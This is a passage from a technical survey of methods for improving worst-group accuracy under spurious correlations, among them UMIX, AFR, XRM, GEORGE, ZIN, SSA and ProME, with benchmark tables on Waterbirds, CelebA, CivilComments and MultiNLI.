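They set $c$ to 1, so every example keeps some weight, and tune $\eta$. With $\eta = 10$, an example the model gets wrong in 30 of 50 epochs has a weight of 7. With a window of one epoch, the weights would be the same as JTT's with $k = \eta + 1$. The developer still has to choose where the window starts, but a minority example the model happens to get right in one epoch no longer loses all its extra weight.

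UMIX also changes what the final model trains on, so that the weights keep their effect in a large network. Mixup, an existing form of data augmentation, blends random pairs of examples in proportions $\rho$ and $1-\rho$, so the network keeps seeing new inputs. UMIX applies the weights to the blended examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \rho x_i + (1-\rho)x_j, \qquad \ell_{\text{UMIX}} = w_i\,\rho\,\ell(\tilde{x}, y_i) + w_j\,(1-\rho)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, y_j).$$

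Suppose a blend is 70% a waterbird on land, which has a weight of 7, and 30% a landbird on land, which has a weight of 1. The loss is lowest when the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 70% without the weights, or $4.9/(4.9 + 0.3)$, about 94%, with them. The weights change the best prediction even for a network that can fit every blend, because no prediction brings the loss to zero.

The main comparison covers four datasets. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent, except in the last column, which gives only average accuracy. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies confidently.

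| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 56.0 / 92.2 | 70.3 |
| Focal loss | 73.1 / 87.0 | 72.1 / 88.4 | 60.1 / 91.2 | 68.1 |
| CVaR | 77.2 / 90.3 | 76.9 / 86.8 | 62.3 / 89.1 | 70.5 |
| CVaR with trimming (DORO) | 77.0 / 91.5 | 75.6 / 89.6 | 64.1 / 90.0 | 67.3 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO | 74.0 / 88.8 | 78.4 / 87.7 | 64.2 / 89.4 | 68.0 |
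| $\chi^2$ DRO with trimming (DORO) | 76.0 / 89.5 | 75.6 / 87.0 | 63.8 / 90.1 | 68.0 |
| JTT | 86.0 / 93.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 67.4 / 90.7 | 69.1 |
| UMIX | 90.0 / 93.0 | 85.3 / 90.1 | 70.1 / 90.6 | 75.1 |

UMIX has the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets with a worst-group result, four points above JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example, reached 90.6% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. Camelyon17 tests domain generalisation, because its training and test images show tissue from different hospitals.

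Unweighted mixup had a worst-group accuracy of 56.2% on Waterbirds, below ERM, so the weights are essential there. On CivilComments it reached 67.2%, closing most of the gap between ERM and UMIX. On Camelyon17, mixup restricted to pairs from the same group and class scored 75.5%, slightly above UMIX. Mixing examples may therefore account for much of UMIX's gain on CivilComments and Camelyon17.

When Han and colleagues chose the final model's epoch by average validation accuracy, without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. These small drops in accuracy are encouraging, but they chose only the epoch this way, so the other settings may still have depended on group labels.

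The paper also proves a tighter bound on the gap between training and test loss than for weighted ERM, when the data vary in far fewer directions than they have features. The proof covers generalised linear models, not deep networks. An extended version, *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023), adds weights based on group labels, for when those are available, and a form of blending that pastes a patch of one image into another. The general method is called RMIX.

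UMIX assumes that the training data contain no inherent noise. Han and colleagues explain that it is usually impossible to tell noisy examples from minority ones under subpopulation shift. If an annotator labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the model's prediction will probably disagree with the label in most epochs, so the example's weight will be close to the maximum of $\eta + 1$.

### Signals from a fully trained model

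The choice of stopping epoch disappears if the first model can train to convergence. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, make this possible by holding out a fifth of the training data, on which even a fully trained network still gets many minority examples wrong. AFR trains a network by ERM on the other four-fifths and gives each held-out example the weight

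$$w_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one over the number of held-out examples in that class. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example at 5% gets about 52 times the weight of one in the same class at 95%. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an equal division.

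AFR then retrains only the last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from the original coefficients. This adds an average of 6% to ERM's training time, compared with 205% for JTT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with most figures taken from Liu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
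| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

AFR matches or slightly beats JTT with a fraction of the compute. Performance also seems less sensitive to $\gamma$ than to the stopping epoch. On Waterbirds, AFR's worst-group accuracy stayed well above ERM's for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 30. Part of this stability comes from the class weights, because AFR still balances the classes at $\gamma = 0$ and improves considerably on ERM there.

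*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) presents a method that needs no held-out data. It is based on the idea that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but has to memorise minority examples individually, which makes its predictions for them more fragile. The method blurs each training image and records whether the fully trained network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. For identifying minority examples, precision was 36.6% and recall was 70.4%, close to the values in the first row of the error-set table.

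Kumar divides each class by whether an image's prediction changed, then samples the four resulting pseudo-groups equally. By a rough calculation, the true minority groups receive about 22% of the weight, compared with 50% if the groups were known. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8% with the pseudo-groups, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. Kumar suggests that giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm compared with missing a minority image.

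The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and did not test class balancing on its own. The signal may also have a simpler explanation. A strong blur removes a bird's fine detail but leaves most of a forest or lake recognisable, so the network may classify a blurred waterbird on land as a landbird whether or not it memorised the original. If so, blurring could fail when the spurious attribute is itself a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray.

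Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, restrict what the second stage can change. Their method, MARLA (apparently known earlier as LEIA), has three steps after ordinary training:

1. Weight held-out examples by the same exponential rule as AFR, but without class balancing.
2. Find the few directions in which the weighted examples' features vary most.
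3. Learn a correction to the model's class scores that uses only those directions.

The last layer of a two-class ResNet-50 has 4,096 coefficients, while a correction along ten directions has only 20, which leaves far fewer ways to overfit a few heavily weighted examples. The correction also assumes that the directions of greatest variation include those along which the model fails.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested MARLA on seven datasets without group labels, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best method on the other two. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, it improved on ERM by 6.1 points. Some of the competing scores came from the original papers rather than new runs, so the ranking is less reliable than one from a fully matched comparison.

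### When the minority is not what the model finds hard

All the methods so far assume that minority examples are harder for the first model. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls as training continues. The early-stopped model is therefore more accurate on the worst group than the fully trained one, which is the opposite of what JTT assumes.

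Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), instead compares the class probabilities from the early-stopped and fully trained models and selects the held-out examples where they differ most. It then finetunes the last layer on those examples, sampling the classes equally. The two models should disagree more about minority examples if one relies more on the spurious attribute than the other, and LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model. Computing disagreement does not require class labels, so annotators need to label only the selected examples, which were less than 3% of the held-out data.

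The next table compares the worst-group accuracy (%) of different ways of choosing the held-out examples for the last layer. CivilComments has only four groups here, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

| Held-out examples used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes not balanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| All, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
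| Random selection | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Mistakes of the fully trained model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Mistakes of the early-stopped model | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement with a copy using dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Disagreement with the early-stopped model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Group-balanced, using group labels (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

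Disagreement with the early-stopped model is the only signal that comes close to DFR on all four datasets. But on CivilComments, nearly all of the gain comes from balancing the classes, since even random selection scores 80.5%, and selecting misclassified examples lowers the score substantially. The Waterbirds scores are inflated because the held-out data come from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. On CelebA, disagreement beats random selection by a few points, but the random scores varied widely between runs. MultiNLI gives the clearest evidence that choosing examples helps, and selecting misclassified examples works at least as well there as disagreement.

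Class-balanced last-layer retraining is therefore a strong baseline that needs no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues also tried it without extra data, training the network on 95% of the available examples and retraining the last layer on the rest. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM trained on all the examples, with no tuning. The split lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, probably because the network needed the held-out data. They could not explain why the method helps, since both parts of the data are equally imbalanced.

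The first model can also make the same mistakes on a small minority and a much larger group. In JTT's error set on CelebA, about three-quarters of the examples are blond women and only 9% are blond men. By the error-set formula, no factor $k$ can give blond men more than about 9% of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues tested a more flexible rule by training a neural network to balance the groups' weights as well as possible, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network could not balance the groups on CelebA. Retraining the last layer with truly group-balanced weights reached 86%, compared with AFR's 82.0%. Closing that gap would require other information about the examples, such as their features.

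The weights can help even when the error set has low precision. On MultiNLI, the worst group is 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of JTT's error set. Liu and colleagues upweighted the error set by a factor of 6, which would raise the group's share of the total weight to only 1.7%. But the error set also contains few contradictions with a negation word, so after weighting, the share of sentence pairs with a negation word that are contradictions falls from 76% to about 53%. The weights therefore weaken the correlation between negation and contradiction mostly by reducing the relative influence of examples that follow it, which may be why worst-group accuracy still rose by 4.7 points.

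A minority group may also be no harder to predict than the rest. GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, has few patients in some groups defined by age and sex. Gourabathina and colleagues found that ERM reached 95.1% average accuracy and 93.3% worst-group accuracy on GRACE, so ERM's mistakes are not strongly concentrated in any group. Without group labels for tuning, JTT and AFR had much lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, probably because most of the examples they upweighted were simply hard to predict, like the high-risk patients in Pfohl and colleagues' hospital records.

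## Inferring the groups first and weighting by them

An error set only separates the training examples a first model gets right from those it gets wrong. Some methods try to recover the groups themselves. They assign each training example to a pseudo-group, then apply balanced weights or group DRO as if the assignments were true group labels. This can only work if the available data contain enough information to identify the groups, and inputs and class labels alone generally do not.

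### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose a developer has 10,000 images of digits in two equally common classes. Each digit's shape and colour each point to one of the classes. Shape points to the right class in 75% of the images and colour in 85%, and the two are independent within each class.

If colour is spurious, the link between shape and class will hold at deployment, but colour may point to the right class in only 10% of images. The roles are reversed if shape is spurious. The table shows the weights that would balance the groups in each case.

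| Features that point to the right class | Images | Weight if colour is spurious | Weight if shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| Neither | 375 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

The two worlds need different weights, but their images and classes are the same. A method that uses only the images and classes will therefore produce the same weights and model in both, apart from random variation in training. A model that relies on shape would be 75% accurate at deployment in the first world and 10% in the second. A model that relies on colour would score 10% and 85%. A model that chooses at random whenever shape and colour disagree would score 42.5% and 47.5%.

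Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed this example and proved that the problem is general. They define the useful features as the direct causes of the class. They show that whenever the data contain spurious features, a different process could have generated exactly the same data with some of those features as direct causes of the class.

They also built both worlds as image datasets and compared several methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every part of the data. It received the true division of the training images into two parts with different correlations, while EIIL, described below, had to infer a division. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

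| Method | Shape useful, colour spurious | Colour useful, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true division | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the useful feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Only the methods with extra information did well in both worlds. A group-inference method may therefore score high on one benchmark only because its assumptions fit that benchmark.

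### Side information that separates the worlds

The extra information can be something other than a group label. In Lin and colleagues' example, the images come from two sources of equal size. If colour is spurious, shape points to the right class in 75% of the images from each source, while colour does so in 80% from one and 90% from the other. If shape is spurious, colour points to the right class in 85% of the images from each source, while shape does so in 80% from one and 70% from the other. Recording each image's source is therefore enough to show which feature is stable.

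ZIN uses side information $Z$ of this kind, such as the time or place of a recording. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example to a pseudo-group, and it looks for the assignment that makes the current model's features least stable. The model then learns to avoid features whose relationship to the class changes between pseudo-groups. Write $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the class $Y$ once the quantities after the bar are known. Lin and colleagues require two conditions:

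$$H(Y \mid X_{\text{useful}}, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{useful}}) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_k) - H(Y \mid X_k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho,$$

where the second condition must hold for every spurious feature $X_k$. In other words, the side information must add nothing about the class once the useful features are known, but it must reveal that each spurious feature is unstable. Under some further assumptions, they prove that these conditions are enough for ZIN to select the useful features, and that it can fail if either is violated. The proof covers selecting features and learning linear combinations of them, not the general nonlinear features of deep networks.

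One experiment with ZIN used CelebA to predict whether a person was smiling, with gender as the misleading attribute. ERM's accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one other facial attribute as side information, but it reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

The wrong side information can make ZIN less accurate. Lin and colleagues predicted land cover from satellite data, training on other continents and testing on Africa. ERM was 58.3% accurate, while ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as side information and 62.5% accurate with climate variables. Climate helps predict whether land is forest or grassland, which violates the first condition.

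A second dataset can also supply the missing information, but only if its groups occur in different proportions. In 2024, Han and Zou proposed GIC, a method that infers groups from such a dataset. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes GIC as training a classifier for the spurious attribute whose predictions vary under distribution shift. In the digit example, suppose shape still pointed to the right class in 75% of a second dataset but colour did so in only 60%. Comparing the datasets would identify colour as spurious, and the classifier's predictions could then divide each class into pseudo-groups. This assumes that the stable feature is the useful one.

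### Clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduces GEORGE, a method that needs no side information. It assumes that groups sharing a class label still form separate clusters in a network's features. One motivating example is a chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one are those who most need a diagnosis.

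GEORGE has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM to predict the class.
2. Take each example's features from just before the last layer and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Train a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

It also assigns the validation examples to clusters and uses worst-cluster accuracy to choose which checkpoint to keep, so that choice doesn't require group labels.

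Sohoni and colleagues argue that a large accuracy gap makes two groups easier to separate. If two groups in the same class had identical distributions of features, the last layer would be equally accurate on both. Suppose instead that a network classifies 95% of landbirds on land correctly but only 35% of landbirds on water. Given equal numbers of each, guessing "on land" whenever the network is right would identify the background correctly 80% of the time:

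$$\frac{0.95 + (1 - 0.35)}{2} = 0.80.$$

The features must therefore contain some information about the groups on which the model does worst. A clustering algorithm may still miss it and divide the birds by pose or size instead.

Across four image-classification tasks, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true labels. In a comparison that Garg and colleagues compiled in 2026, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy is 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. Group DRO with true labels reaches about 90% on both. On CelebA, blond men may not form a distinct cluster in a network trained to recognise hair colour.

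### Partitions based on a biased model

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) assumes that a reference model relies on the spurious attribute. It looks for the split of the training data into pseudo-groups where the relationship between that model's outputs and the true labels differs most. Suppose the reference model uses only the background of a bird photograph. The best split puts birds on their usual background in one pseudo-group and the rest in the other. A land background then always means "landbird" in the first pseudo-group and "waterbird" in the second.

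The algorithm has no background labels, so it starts by giving each example a probability of belonging to each pseudo-group. It adjusts these probabilities to maximise the IRM penalty, which measures how much the loss within each pseudo-group would fall if the reference model's outputs were rescaled. It then trains a new model on the resulting pseudo-groups, using IRM or group DRO.

Using group DRO as the second stage raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% with the true groups. A partly trained reference model worked better on Waterbirds than a fully trained one. On CivilComments, a faster version of the algorithm separated the reference model's mistakes from its correct predictions, as JTT does, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

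Creager and colleagues tested the assumption on coloured digits by varying the share of wrong class labels. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the recorded class better than shape did, so the reference model relied on colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the reference model relied on shape. ERM then did well, but EIIL failed because it trained the new model to avoid shape, the useful feature.

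Lin and colleagues criticise EIIL because it can assign each example to a pseudo-group separately, so the division can depend on the class. In the extreme case, each pseudo-group contains only one class, so the pseudo-group determines the class and even useful features look unstable. This violates their first condition.

Cross-risk minimisation, or XRM, makes a reference model more biased on purpose. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, train two networks, each on a random half of the data. For each example, the network that is not training on it makes a prediction. With two classes and a confidence of $p$ in that prediction, XRM replaces the example's class label with the prediction with probability

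$$2p - 1.$$

If one network classifies an unseen waterbird on land as a landbird with 90% confidence, the other network has an 80% chance of training on it as a landbird. The second network then relies more on the background, and its own mistakes make the first do the same. At 50% confidence the probability of relabeling is zero, so random guesses early in training change few labels.

After training, XRM compares the predictions with the original labels. An example goes into the "mistake" pseudo-group of its class if either network misclassifies it. The same rule divides the validation set. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the networks' settings by picking the run that ends with the most changed labels, so none of these steps needs true group labels. On Waterbirds, the changed labels belonged almost entirely to the two smallest groups.

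The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The second column lists the groups used in both training and tuning.

| Training method | Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Classes only | 67.3 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
| Group DRO | XRM | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Group DRO | Human labels | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
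| Group resampling | XRM | 82.0 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Group resampling | Human labels | 87.3 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 73.4 |

With XRM's pseudo-groups, group DRO scores within two points of its result with human labels on every dataset. Tuning without group labels matters here, because Pezeshki and colleagues report that without them EIIL reaches only 64.5% on Waterbirds, below ERM's 66.4%. XRM's pseudo-groups work less well with resampling and worse still with downsampling, which scored 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% with human labels. Unlike group DRO, resampling and downsampling fix each pseudo-group's influence before training.

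Inferred groups can also be more useful than recorded ones. On coloured digits, group DRO scored 10.1% with the human labels and 69.7% with XRM's pseudo-groups. The human labels record which of two sources an image came from. Colour predicts the class in both sources, so balancing the sources leaves the correlation in place.

XRM still cannot distinguish between the two worlds. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM with group DRO on their own versions of both. It scored 71% when colour was spurious, compared with 37% for ERM, but 57% when shape was spurious, compared with 85% for ERM. They recommend XRM for problems where the feature a network learns fastest is probably spurious. Developers have to judge this from their knowledge of the task, because they cannot confirm it from the training data.

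### How wrong pseudo-groups distort the weights

Suppose a minority makes up a share $m$ of a class. An algorithm divides the class into two pseudo-groups, and the one meant for the minority receives a fraction $r$ of the true minority and a fraction $f$ of the majority. If the developer gives both pseudo-groups equal total weight, the true minority's share of the class's weight is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{mr}{mr + (1-m)f} + \frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r) + (1-m)(1-f)}\right].$$

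The table gives this share for a 5% minority, about the proportion of landbirds that appear on water in Waterbirds.

| Minority correctly assigned | Majority wrongly assigned | Minority's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 51% |
| 80% | 2% | 34% |
| 80% | 10% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% | 7% |

As with error sets, wrongly including majority examples in the inferred minority group does far more harm than leaving out minority examples, and the weighted data no longer match the intended target mixture.

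The number of clusters also affects the weighting. With a single cluster per class, weighting the clusters equally only balances the classes. If an algorithm finds the minority correctly but splits the majority into nine clusters, equal weighting gives the minority a tenth of the class's weight instead of half. Group DRO avoids this by concentrating on the cluster with the highest loss, but that cluster may be a tiny set of odd or mislabelled images.

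Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, while asking for too many clusters produced spurious ones and made estimates of worst-group performance pessimistic and unstable. Their method, GEORGE, therefore chooses an initial number of clusters automatically, splits them further to find small ones, and removes those that seem spurious. Lin and colleagues found that the number of pseudo-groups had little effect on ZIN, but ZIN can divide the data only by the side information it receives.

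Several spurious attributes create a harder problem. Suppose that among 10,000 photographs of landbirds, 500 have a water background and 1,000 have a watermark that is usually found on photographs of waterbirds. If the reference model relies only on the background, a perfect division by its mistakes balances the backgrounds. If the two attributes are independent, the misleading watermark still appears on 10% of the weighted data, so a new model can switch from the background to the watermark. If no photograph has both a water background and the misleading watermark, the weights make matters worse. The watermark's share falls to

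$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1{,}000}{9{,}500} \approx 5.3\%,$$

so its absence becomes a more reliable sign of a landbird than before. Balancing both attributes requires four pseudo-groups per class, while XRM's rule produces two. Repeating the division could in principle uncover the second attribute, at the cost of smaller pseudo-groups and more errors.

### Inferred groups in 2026

Garg and colleagues keep the inferred groups as part of the final model, which they call a neural classification tree. The model learns to predict the class, then splits each class into an "easy" group, which it classified correctly, and a "hard" group, which it misclassified. Each group gets its own output, and the model trains again to predict both the class and the group. It can repeat the split once more. For a new image, the highest-scoring output indicates both the predicted class and whether the image resembles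 the easy or the hard examples.

The method decides when to stop dividing by checking accuracy on the worst pseudo-group in the validation set, so it needs no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, reached 92.5% and 84.4% with the same access to labels. On a digit dataset in which one digit was rare, the tree scored 93.7%, slightly below ERM's 93.9%. Many of the competing scores came from earlier papers.

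The tree separated the groups only partly. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird part contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy part contained 92.3% of those on land. For blond people in CelebA, the hard part contained 73.3% of the men, and the easy part contained 74.2% of the women. If those rates held in the training set and a developer weighted the easy and hard parts equally, landbirds on water would have about 18% of the landbirds' weight by the formula above, but blond men would have only about 8% of the blond class's weight, up from 5.7%. The tree may avoid some of this problem because it gives the hard part a separate output. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that when a class is severely imbalanced, even a low rate of misassignment can leave the minority outnumbered in its own branch.

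*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores but uses group labels in its second stage. The first stage trains a network briefly by ERM and averages its feature vectors within each class. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's average minus its similarity to the other class's average. ProME splits the training data at the median margin, on the assumption that examples with a misleading background or other attribute have low margins.

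Because the two halves are equal in size, weighting them equally does not change the loss. ProME relies instead on an invariance penalty, which combines the IRM term with a term that grows with the difference between the two halves' average losses. In the second stage, ProME applies deep feature reweighting to several saved copies of the network, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy on those data.

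Wang and colleagues compared ProME with earlier methods that also use validation group labels for both fitting and selection. Qiao and colleagues' group-robust sample reweighting performed best of these on average. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO, no group labels | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
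| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| Group-robust sample reweighting | 92.9 | 87.0 | 71.7 | 83.9 |
| ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

The average rises from 83.9% to 87.0%, and about three-quarters of that gain comes from CivilComments. The earlier scores are published figures rather than new runs under the same conditions, so part of the gain may be due to differences in training or tuning.

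ProME's theory offers little support for the inferred groups in this setting. If every true group's distribution is within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of some pseudo-group's, the worst true group's error is at most $\rho$ higher than the worst pseudo-group's. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of a pseudo-group containing half the images, about 2,400. For that group $\rho$ is at least 0.97, so the bound rules out almost no error rate.

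Experiments on Waterbirds also suggest that the second stage does most of the work. Wang and colleagues changed one element of the first stage at a time:

| First stage | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Division by margin, with penalty | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Division by loss, with penalty | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Division by margin, no penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |
| Division by a separate, frozen network's margins | 69.0 | 90.6 |

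Before refitting, the worst-group accuracies differ by up to 12 points. Afterwards they differ by at most 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, and removing the invariance penalty makes no clear difference. The data used for refitting matter much more. With the first stage unchanged, fitting the last layer on group-balanced validation data gave 92.5%, compared with 73.8% for group-balanced training data, which the network had already seen.

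## Learning weights from a small group-labelled set

A small set of examples with group labels can reveal which feature is spurious when inputs and class labels alone cannot. Usually, a few hundred or a few thousand examples have group labels, and a much larger training set has only class labels. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) argued in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that some trusted set of this kind is necessary, because a high loss can mean either that an example is rare or that its label is wrong.

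A developer can train directly on the labelled examples, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does when it fits a new last layer to a group-balanced set. The size of the rarest group then limits how much data the last layer can learn from. The developer can also train a model to predict groups and use its predictions as group labels for the rest of the data. A third option is to keep the labelled set out of training and adjust the weights of the other examples until a model trained on them does well on every labelled group.

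All of these depend on how many minority examples the labelled set contains. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) lists 182 blond men among the 19,867 images in CelebA's validation set. A random 5% sample of that set would contain about nine.

### Predicting the missing group labels

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, proposed SSA, which predicts the spurious attribute for every training example:

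1. Split the labelled set in half, one half to train the attribute predictor and the other to tune it.
2. Split the unlabelled training set into three parts. For each part, train a predictor on the labelled half and the other two parts.
3. Use that predictor to assign an attribute to every example in the remaining part. The attribute and the known class label together give a pseudo-group.
4. Train the final model by group DRO on the pseudo-groups, and tune it on the labelled set.

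In step 2, the predictor learns from unlabelled examples by treating its own confident predictions as correct. It tends to become confident about large groups first, which biases it towards them. On CelebA, a fixed confidence threshold admitted 45,897 non-blond women but only 712 blond men. SSA therefore keeps the threshold at 95% for the rarest group and sets the others so that all groups contribute similar numbers of examples, in this case between 501 and 716 each. These thresholds apply only while the predictor trains. In step 3, every example receives a pseudo-group, however uncertain the prediction.

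The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) as the number of labels falls. JTT uses the labels only for tuning.

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds, SSA | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, SSA | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 88.9 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 87.1 | 76.0 | 86.7 | 82.2 |

Group DRO with true labels for the whole training set reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA in the same experiments, so SSA matched it with a tenth of the validation labels. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, cutting the labels to 5% lowered SSA's score by less than half a point.

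The Waterbirds result is easier to achieve than it looks because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. Five percent of that set is about 60 images, including six or seven waterbirds on land. A random sample of 60 training images would have about an even chance of containing none.

CelebA is a harder test because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set. With 5% of the labels, the labelled set had eight blond men, four of them in the half used to train the predictor. The predictor correctly classified the sex of 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. If those rates held across the training set, weighting the two pseudo-groups equally would give blond men about 20% of the blond class's weight, by the formula in the previous section. With 10% of the labels, the rates were 83.6% and 95.1%, and blond men would get 26%. Both shares are well above the 8% estimated for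 Garg and colleagues' tree, which had no group labels.

SSA's main drawback is computing time. On Waterbirds, training the three predictors took about nine hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the group DRO stage.

### Choosing weights by their effect on a target set

A developer can also choose the weights without assigning groups to the training examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $i$ and $L_g^{\text{target}}$ the average loss on group $g$ in the labelled target set. The weights solve a two-level problem:

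$$\min_{w}\; \max_g\; L_g^{\text{target}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The inner problem is ordinary weighted training. The outer problem looks for the weights whose trained model has the lowest worst-group loss on the target set.

Trying out different weights and retraining each time would be far too slow. An algorithm needs to estimate how the target loss would change if one example had slightly more weight. Suppose training takes a single gradient step from $\theta$:

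$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta).$$

Only one term contains $w_i$, so the derivative of $\theta'$ with respect to $w_i$ is $-\eta \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$. Writing $L_T$ for the target loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_T(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L_T(\theta')^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Giving an example more weight helps if its gradient points in a similar direction to the target loss's gradient, because a step that lowers the example's loss then also lowers the target loss. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the extra weight does harm.

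Ren and colleagues apply this rule to every training batch. They start with all weights at zero, compute the derivatives, set the weight of any harmful example to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. They then take the real training step with those weights. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training. In a test on distinguishing the digits 4 and 9, a balanced target set of only ten images kept the increase in error to about two points when one class was 200 times as common as the other. But they minimised the average loss on the target set and did not test spurious correlations.

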